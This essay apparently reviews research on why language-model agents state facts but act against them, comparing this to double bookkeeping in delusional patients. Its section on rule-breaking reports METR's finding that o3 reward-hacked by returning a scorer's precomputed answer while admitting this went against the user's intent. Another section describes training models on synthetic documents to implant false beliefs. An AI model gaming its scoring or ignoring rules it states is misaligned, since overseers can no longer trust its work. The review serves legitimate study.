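If researchers tell an agent what each outcome is worth, they do not have to infer its values. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, gave three models simple two-player games with the payoffs written out. The opponent chose between actions A and B with fixed probabilities, which the model had to work out from earlier rounds.

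The probes usually estimated the opponent's strategy better than the models' own reports did. In about 95 percent of games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action for the belief the probes decoded. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, closed only about a third of the distance between random play and the best possible play, although the probes showed that its activations contained nearly all the information it needed. The models also failed to make the best use of the beliefs they reported.

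This is better evidence of a gap than the maze results, because it does not depend on guessing the agent's goal. But the prompt required the models to answer with only a single letter, and in the maze the gap was largest when the model had no chance to reason. Some of the losses may not involve beliefs about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models were biased toward particular action letters. In their sample prompt, B has a higher payoff than A whatever the opponent does, yet the agent chose A in two of the three rounds printed.

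Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three other small models on five games, a mix of card, bidding and board games. After each action, they asked the model in a separate call what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The models chose an action that was best for their stated belief 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected by chance.

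In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where a near-optimal player would have varied its action, the model took the same action regardless of its situation. A model that does this isn't acting on any belief about its opponent. When Kingston and colleagues considered only cases where the action did vary with the situation, the match was 17 points above chance for the Mistral model and 19 for the Qwen model, but slightly below chance for the OLMo model.

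Kingston and colleagues caution that the model may have ignored its stated belief or acted on a different, unstated one, because the belief and the action come from separate calls. The two calls also described the opponent differently.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show that two runs of one model can reach different beliefs from the same facts. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Smolin and Wilder generally predicted a model's decisions and reports better when both followed the same reasoning. Researchers could use this method on the wall cases by copying the agent's reasoning just before it moves, then having the agent answer a question about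 the wall from one copy and choose a direction from the other.

### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to ask seven models how likely various future events were. They then showed each model the market's implied probability and asked it to bet. A model that assigns an event a 70 percent chance should bet on it if the market's implied probability is 50 percent.

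No model bet in the direction of its stated belief more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models were inconsistent more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple problems such as a fair coin toss. The models also tended to choose the same side when the researchers changed the payoff rule, so they weren't betting at random.

The models saw the market's probability only after stating their own, so it gave them new information. A sensible forecaster who had said 70 percent might move to 60 after seeing the market's 50. But that forecaster should still bet on the event, so updating on the market's probability explains smaller bets better than it explains bets against the event.

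Misunderstanding how betting works could explain more of the bets that seem to contradict a model's stated beliefs. Suppose a model thinks an event has a 30 percent chance and the market odds imply 10 percent. The model should bet that the event will happen, because the odds are generous. A novice might bet against it because it probably won't happen. That bet would be a mistake, but the belief would still be guiding it.

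The same models did better on another test, in which Pal and colleagues told them their answers were wrong and recorded whether they switched. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means a model always keeps its more confident answers more often than its less confident ones, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. How well a model's actions match its beliefs evidently depends a great deal on the kind of action.

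### When statements predict decisions

Results from newer models are more favorable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then separately asked them to diagnose the patient or decline. They tested two things that should be true of anyone who acts on a stated probability, without assuming that the models had any particular goal.

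A model's choices should shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. This clearly held in 9 of 16 combinations of model and medical task, and only one clearly violated it. The stated probability should also reflect all the model's information relevant to the diagnosis. If it does, then once the probability is known, learning which diagnosis the model chose should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill.

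All 16 combinations failed the second test, because the models' decisions contained information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out. The amount was usually small for the stronger models. Taking the decision into account reduced prediction errors by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

Smolin and Wilder tested the connection more broadly by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game called Werewolf in which players have hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that called for a decision.

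Smolin and Wilder then estimated a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance they got from using all the other answers.

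They also described the same decision in several equivalent ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one-third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that paid two to one. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra. Pal and colleagues tested older models on bets, so their results probably overstate how inconsistent the best current models are.

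This is the strongest evidence that a model's statements can predict its actions well, but it comes from single decisions about described cases. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs predict actions as well in other tasks, such as those that require an agent to act over many steps.

### Training a model to hold a false fact

These experiments tested beliefs the models already had. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead implanted false facts to test whether a model that had learned to repeat a claim would also act on it.

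For each false fact, researchers had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. One set claimed that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After training, the researchers gave the model practical tasks where the temperature mattered but they didn't ask about it directly, such as writing code for a smart oven.

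The trained models usually acted on the false fact. They also used it in estimates that depended on it less directly, such as a bakery's spending on oven maintenance. The main exceptions were blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear responses from the rates.

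Slocum and colleagues obtained similar behavior by putting a persuasive case for the false fact in the model's instructions. When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, the models trained on documents mostly defended it, while those that had only read it in their instructions often gave it up. Models that act on a claim in the same way can therefore differ in whether they keep defending it when challenged.

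The gravity example differs from the wall cases, in which the model reported the truth but acted inconsistently with it. Here, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The two responses again came from separate tests, and the instruction to look for errors probably explains why they differed.

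To get firmer beliefs from instructions alone, later researchers trained a model to accept any facts listed in a special section of its prompt (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026). The model held these facts more firmly than an ordinary model that had only read them, but it withstood repeated objections less well than models trained on a particular fact.

These results may not apply to ordinary models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when researchers ask the same question several times, but models with narrow extra training often take incompatible positions. So some of the inconsistency in a model with an implanted fact may be a side effect of the training. Still, Slocum and colleagues' main result is that models usually act on an implanted claim if it is reasonably plausible.

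### Rules that agents state and break

The mismatch can be more serious when agents have to follow rules. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, tested advanced models on programming and AI research tasks. Some models got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, when the task was to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that.

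Cheating was rare in most tasks. METR found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one research task. Models can explain why cheating is wrong and will say that they would never do it. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted.

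METR also tested instructions against cheating on one task, running o3 20 times with each version of the prompt. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences.

These results show fairly clearly that o3 could recognize a breach of the rules and commit it anyway. They don't quite show it stating a rule and then breaking it, because METR asked about the user's intention after the model had made its plan, and in the experiment with instructions the user stated the rule. But METR's question referred to a plan the model had just produced, so this is closer to a direct conflict than the reports about walls.

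Models trained to get high scores may also have learned to pursue them even when that means breaking rules they know. This would be less puzzling than a failure to act on a belief. A person who cheats in an exam usually knows the rules but wants a good mark more than they want to obey them. METR thinks the models it tested understand the user's goals but are misaligned with them. It also mentions that they may treat some tests as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge.

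How much instructions help probably varies. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) covers leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios, and reports that small changes to the prompt had a large effect on how often the models showed behavior resembling reward hacking. METR's finding that instructions barely mattered comes from one model on one task, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

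A simple game of chance gives a closer example of a model stating what it should do and then doing something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested a model that chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, the model calculated a score for every option based on its payoffs so far, with a bonus for options it had rarely tried. The right choice was the option with the highest score.

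The model's calculations identified the right option 89 percent of the time, but it often then chose a different one. In many cases it chose the best option it had already tried over a better-scoring one it hadn't. The calculation and the choice were part of the same response, so the researchers did not need a separate run to test whether the model could identify the right option. The rule also served only to get the best result, so breaking it had no obvious benefit.

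## Does the mismatch in language models fit double bookkeeping?

An agent that can report a wall and still walks into it is like the man who says that the nurses are poisoning him and then eats his dinner, in that their actions do not fit their statements. No published paper seems to compare double bookkeeping with language model agents. The closest is *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' errors with hallucination and with confabulation, in which people fill gaps in memory with invented stories.

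### When a model's statement is evidence of a belief

We take a person's sincere assertion as evidence of a belief because people usually say what they think. A language model learns to write by predicting human text, and then from ratings of its answers, so it may produce a sentence for reasons unrelated to whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine its output. The better this representation meets four conditions, the more it resembles belief:

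- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about questions the model should be able to answer. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence:** it treats a sentence and its rewording alike, treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, and also covers compound sentences.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
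- **Use:** the model relies on it, as an agent relies on beliefs, to decide what to output.

No single condition is enough. Earlier researchers trained probes for accuracy alone, and these did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence alone cannot pick out truth either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

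A language model using a representation is the counterpart of a person acting on a belief. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers could alter its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it represents the sentence as false, then ask it what to take on a rainy day. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it had been using the representation. Nobody has run this test on the maze agent's information about walls. Okcu and colleagues edited activations to change the agent's choice of move, not its representation of the maze.

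In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein gave two reasons to doubt that behavior alone could reveal a model's beliefs. One was that models did little except produce text. The other was that we can get honest forecasts from people by paying them for accuracy, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. The first reason is much weaker now that agents carry out long tasks. The second still matters, because an action reveals a belief only if we know the agent's goal.

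Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"*, takes nearly the opposite approach. In his view, belief depends on how something behaves or would behave, and on its conscious experience, but not on its internal architecture. Nobody knows whether models have experiences, so he suggests attributing to some of them a kind of belief that does not imply that they are conscious.

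On this account, a model's statement is good evidence of a belief only if the other dispositions of a believer tend to accompany it. Smolin and Wilder found that these dispositions often do accompany statements in the most capable models, at least in single decisions. They also suggest why a mismatch need not rule out belief. A weaker model might call an event 60 percent likely and still refuse a favorable bet on it, because it uses different scales to convert the same degree of belief into a stated probability and into a bet.

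Some researchers instead think of a model as playing characters, so that its statements express what the character believes. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument that ChatGPT really has beliefs and goals. We can predict what it will say by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant that has them, which suggests that it does. But we can also predict what a well-written character in a novel will do, and nobody concludes from this that the character has a mind.

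In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play figures such as Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. They applied truth probes to claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light.

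The model took on the characters' identities almost perfectly. But the training raised the probe score for these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own statement and asked if it was sure, it stood by the claim 14 percent of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised this to 62 percent, but moved the probe score by only 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be measuring something other than truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear. Still, an assertion made in character is weak evidence that the model represents the claim as true.

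### What sincerity could mean

By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, a model would be sincere if its statement came from and matched a representation that met the four conditions. On the role-playing view, the character can be sincere even if the model is not.

Schwitzgebel's view needs more care, because double bookkeeping would be impossible by definition if a sincere statement had to match everything else the speaker was disposed to do. A more useful test of sincerity is whether the model repeats the claim to different listeners, draws conclusions from it and defends it, even when it has nothing to gain.

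Language models show some sensitivity to what sincerity requires. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but asserting them together is absurd because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. This is Moore's paradox. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and the models' responses mostly reflected this. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud.

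This does not show that the models' own assertions express beliefs. Their written reasoning often named the paradox and applied a rule about it, and their judgments of a speaker did not match what they would have said in the speaker's place. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

Lying is a serious complication. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone has said. That is also the best evidence of double bookkeeping. We don't suspect the man in the hospital of lying, partly because he eats in front of the nurses he has accused and gains nothing by accusing them. To show double bookkeeping in a model, researchers would have to rule out deception in a similar way. They would also need to see the model act, because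 if a chatbot only contradicts itself in conversation, we can't tell which statement is its real view.

### Comparing the features

The table compares a typical patient with three kinds of model. The entries for the models are judgments based on a few experiments.

| Feature | Patient with double bookkeeping | Agent that walks into a wall | Model trained on a false fact | Model playing a character |
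|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely asserts something false | Yes | No, its report is true | Arguably | No, it is performing |
| Resists counter-evidence | Yes | Not tested | Often, if the claim is plausible | Depends on the training |
| Has an accurate view that guides conduct | Often | No, the move is wrong | Rarely | Not tested |
| Persists over time | Often for years | Tested on single moves | Yes, across conversations | As long as the prompt or training lasts |
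| Is aware of two standpoints | Often | No evidence | Occasionally mentions both | Not tested |

Persistence means something different in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, partly because a standard model keeps no memory of one conversation in the next. A false fact researchers have trained into a model is there at the start of every conversation, but the model doesn't remember any contradictions it ran into in earlier ones. The patient, by contrast, has had months to notice that the food does him no harm.

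It is also unclear who or what holds the belief in a language model. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the trained model, a single run of it with its own text so far, and the character it is playing. If one run reports the wall and another walks into it, the two runs may disagree, as two people might. In double bookkeeping, the same patient makes the accusation and eats the meal.

Language models show only a faint counterpart to patients' awareness of two standpoints. Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model to hold that cakes bake best at 450°F. In one reasoning trace, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, then settled on 450°F. This resembles knowing that other people disagree, whereas many of the Copenhagen patients described the stranger experience of living in both realities and feeling no need to choose.

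### The mismatch runs the other way

In double bookkeeping, the patient states a false claim but acts on an accurate view, so he still gets his dinner. The mismatch was reversed in the three wall cases, where the model gave a true report but took the wrong action and made no progress.

The maze agent's walking into a wall is more like a slip, as when someone who knows that the kettle is empty switches it on anyway. Slips often come from habits like the agent's early preference for moving right. Weakness of will, in which people know what they should do but give in to something else, fits less well because nothing in the maze tempts the agent to walk into a wall. Weakness of will better describes the agent that calculated the best option in a game of chance and then often chose one it had already tried.

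People without delusions can also say something accurate and fail to act on it. Zheng and colleagues discuss a woman on a glass skywalk who has good grounds for saying that it is safe, but steps back because she still expects the glass to give way. Fear explains her behavior, but nothing comparable explains the agent's.

One earlier result does show a mismatch in the same direction as double bookkeeping, since the diagnoses in Yamin and colleagues' study were better informed than the probabilities the models stated. But those probabilities were only incomplete, and nobody challenged the models to defend them.

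### Do implanted false facts come nearer?

Unlike the maze agent, models trained on a false fact assert and defend a false claim. When Slocum and colleagues told such a model that its training had included something false and asked for its real opinion, it abandoned the claim only slightly more often. Making the model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, also had almost no effect.

But these models usually also act on the claim, so they are more like the woman who had her tap water inspected than the man who ate the hospital food.

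The model's claim also differs from a delusion in its origin. Dutta lists irrationality as a common feature of delusions, meaning that they do not fit the person's evidence. The baking model had trained on about 40,000 documents that supported its claim, so it is more like a misinformed person than someone with a delusion.

Even the exceptions do not fit double bookkeeping. With the false law of gravity, the false claim guided the model's work and the accurate view appeared only in its commentary. This is again the reverse of double bookkeeping, in which a person asserts the false claim but does not act on it.

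Models hold a false fact less firmly when it is supplied in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that when an ordinary model went along with such a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. After being trained to accept facts supplied this way, the model often presented them as its own knowledge. In one case it made up supporting authorities and called the truth outdated.

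The researchers also translated activations from partway through each model's processing into words and checked for terms like "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared in the ordinary model but hardly at all in the trained one. If that measure is reliable, the trained model was not representing the claim as false while asserting it. Double bookkeeping would require it to keep the accurate view and act on it.

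### Other uses of the word "delusion"

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "delusion" for a confident factual error. A wrong answer counts if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers to the same set of questions. If that average were 80 percent, a wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence would be a delusion, and one given with 60 percent would be an ordinary hallucination.

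The share of errors that count as delusions depends heavily on how one measures confidence. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it ranged from 21 to 78 percent on trivia questions. The threshold is also fairly low, because even if a model's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, roughly half of its errors could exceed the average confidence for correct answers.

These errors resemble clinical delusions in one respect, as they are hard to dislodge. The models were less likely to decline the questions that produced them, and when asked to reconsider, they tended to repeat the answer. But Xu and colleagues tested only questions and answers, not whether a model acts on its confident errors, so their results cannot show double bookkeeping or rule it out.

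*Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses "delusion" in an older technical sense, for a model's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about the world. For example, a model that has learned from experts may pick the left of two slot machines by chance, take that choice as a sign that the left machine is better, and keep picking it. Here the mistake guides the model's actions, so this kind of delusion is close to the opposite of an inert one. *Playing with the dials of belief* discusses "AI-associated delusions", fixed false beliefs that develop or grow stronger in *people* during long exchanges with chatbots.

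### Other explanations for the mismatch

**Lost context.** An agent may state a fact and later act against it because the fact has dropped out of its context or has little effect by then. This is unlikely in the maze, since the agent sees the whole grid at every step. It typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before a move, but when questioned along the way, it could usually still report the facts correctly. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation in tasks that last for hours. It would not be double bookkeeping, since a patient who eats the food they say is poisoned can still repeat the accusation.

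The maze results better fit the explanation that information is present but unused. Okcu and colleagues examined 2,465 decisions where the probes had correctly identified the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. The average belief-action gap after reasoning was 0.288 for these decisions, close to the 0.268 for all decisions. Correct information therefore did not close the gap, although the calculation relies on their rough estimate of what the agent valued.

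"Unused" may be too strong. The agent's answers to factual questions slightly improved predictions of whether its preferred move was about to get worse, so the information had some connection with the choice. Like Sass's two books, this explanation also locates the failure between knowing and acting but does not explain why it happens there.

**Different training for speech and action.** Developers may train a model to give answers that people approve of and, separately, to get high scores on tasks. A model could then learn to condemn cheating in conversation and to cheat when a score depends on it, as METR's results suggest. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives a small example of training that mainly affects how a model talks. The researchers rewarded a model for using a false fact without naming the prompt as its source. In new tests, the model cited the prompt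 less often and was better at sticking to the false fact when a user objected, but it did slightly worse on questions that assumed the true fact. Researchers could test this explanation on agents by measuring the mismatch before and after each stage of training.

Role-play could imitate double bookkeeping most closely. A model could state a false claim in character while an accurate representation, which Sturgeon and colleagues found largely intact, guided its actions, just as an actor might shout that the wine is poisoned and then drink it during the interval. If the model was performing, it should give up the claim when asked to drop the character, whereas the patient has no character to drop. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained mostly kept their false claims under a similar instruction, so role-play does not easily explain those claims.

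### Which accounts of delusion carry over?

Schwitzgebel's account of in-between belief applies most easily to language models, because it only requires describing what the model is and is not disposed to do. The maze agent is disposed to answer questions about the wall correctly, but not always to avoid the wall. As with patients, the account describes the mismatch but does not explain it.

Frankish's concept of acceptance fits well with a model that goes along with a claim in its prompt. Like a lawyer who assumes her client's innocence, the model treats the claim as true for a purpose, can often identify its source, and tends to abandon it under pressure. But Frankish's definition requires consciously adopting a policy of treating the claim as true, which the model may not have done.

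The maze gives some support to Dutta's distinction between reflective and unreflective action, because the agent's moves matched its information better after it had reasoned. But for Dutta's account to apply, the agent would also need to have implicitly believed that there was no wall, and a habit of moving right would explain the move without that belief.

Currie's view that patients mistake imagination for belief has a very slight parallel in language models. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted facts from real ones, and one probe partly relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The model might therefore represent the implanted facts a little like suppositions. But the artificial documents used to implant the facts also contained unusual wording, and the probe may have detected only that.

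The malfunctioning beliefs that Miyazono and Bortolotti describe may be easier to study in language models than in people. Their account leaves open whether the CIA patient's delusion reached the mechanisms that control action. Researchers can try to answer the equivalent question about a model by altering its representation of a wall and checking whether its next move changes.

Present evidence does not support applying explanations based on subjective experience to language models. Parnas and colleagues attribute double bookkeeping to an unstable sense that one's thoughts are one's own, and these experiments do not show whether a model has this sense.

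The motivational reply applies only partly to language models. Bayne and Pacherie can appeal to avolition because we know roughly what people want and how illness weakens their pursuit of it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we have no comparable knowledge of what drives a language model, if anything does.

Even so, whether a model acts on a belief can depend on more than the belief's strength. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how dominant each of two competing beliefs was when a model chose between the corresponding answers. When a Llama model was instructed to prioritize the user, one of the beliefs did not have to be as dominant for the model to give the corresponding answer. Instructions may therefore influence whether a model acts on a belief, somewhat as motives do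 in people.

A lack of motivation would not explain the wall cases well. An agent with no interest in the goal might walk into a wall as readily as do anything else, since this leaves it where it was. But this agent wrote long pieces of reasoning about how to reach the goal. Like the man at the kiosk, it did act, and the problem is what it did.

### An experiment that could show the pattern

A convincing test would have to put the assertion and the action in a single run. Suppose an agent manages a simulated bakery and its score depends on how the cakes turn out. Researchers have trained it to claim that cakes bake at 450°F, although the simulated ovens burn them at that temperature. The run has five steps:

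1. Two simulated colleagues ask the agent, at different times, what temperature cakes need.
2. One of them challenges its answer and shows it several recipes that give 350°F.
3. The agent sets the oven for a large order, and burnt cakes would cost it most of its score.
4. Someone asks again what temperature cakes need.
5. The agent has to recall what it told its colleagues earlier.

The fourth step shows whether the agent has changed its mind, and the fifth shows whether it has forgotten. The main outcomes would be as follows.

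| Says after the challenge | Sets the oven to | Says afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 450°F | 450°F | It acts on the false claim |
| 450°F | 350°F | 450°F, and recalls its earlier answers | Double bookkeeping |
| 450°F | 350°F | 350°F | It changed its mind |
| 450°F | 350°F | 450°F, but cannot recall its earlier answers | Forgetting may have played a part |
| 350°F | 450°F | 350°F | The reverse pattern, as in the maze |

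The second outcome would still need several checks. The colleagues should be able to see the oven's dial, and the agent should gain nothing by misleading them, so that it has no reason to lie. The agent should still make the claim when told to drop any role. Some ovens should use Celsius and some orders should call for unusual tins, because an agent that only copied "350" from familiar recipes would then get the setting wrong. The researchers should also repeat the run many times, sometimes without the questions, in case answering them affects what the agent does next.

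The first outcome is the most likely, because models trained on documents usually act on what they have learned. Researchers might produce the second by training a model only to answer questions with the false temperature, without changing its practical knowledge of baking. That would show that training can create the pattern, but not that the pattern arises without such training. To test whether it does, they could take confident errors that ordinary models already defend and design tasks in which acting on those errors would lead to a bad result.
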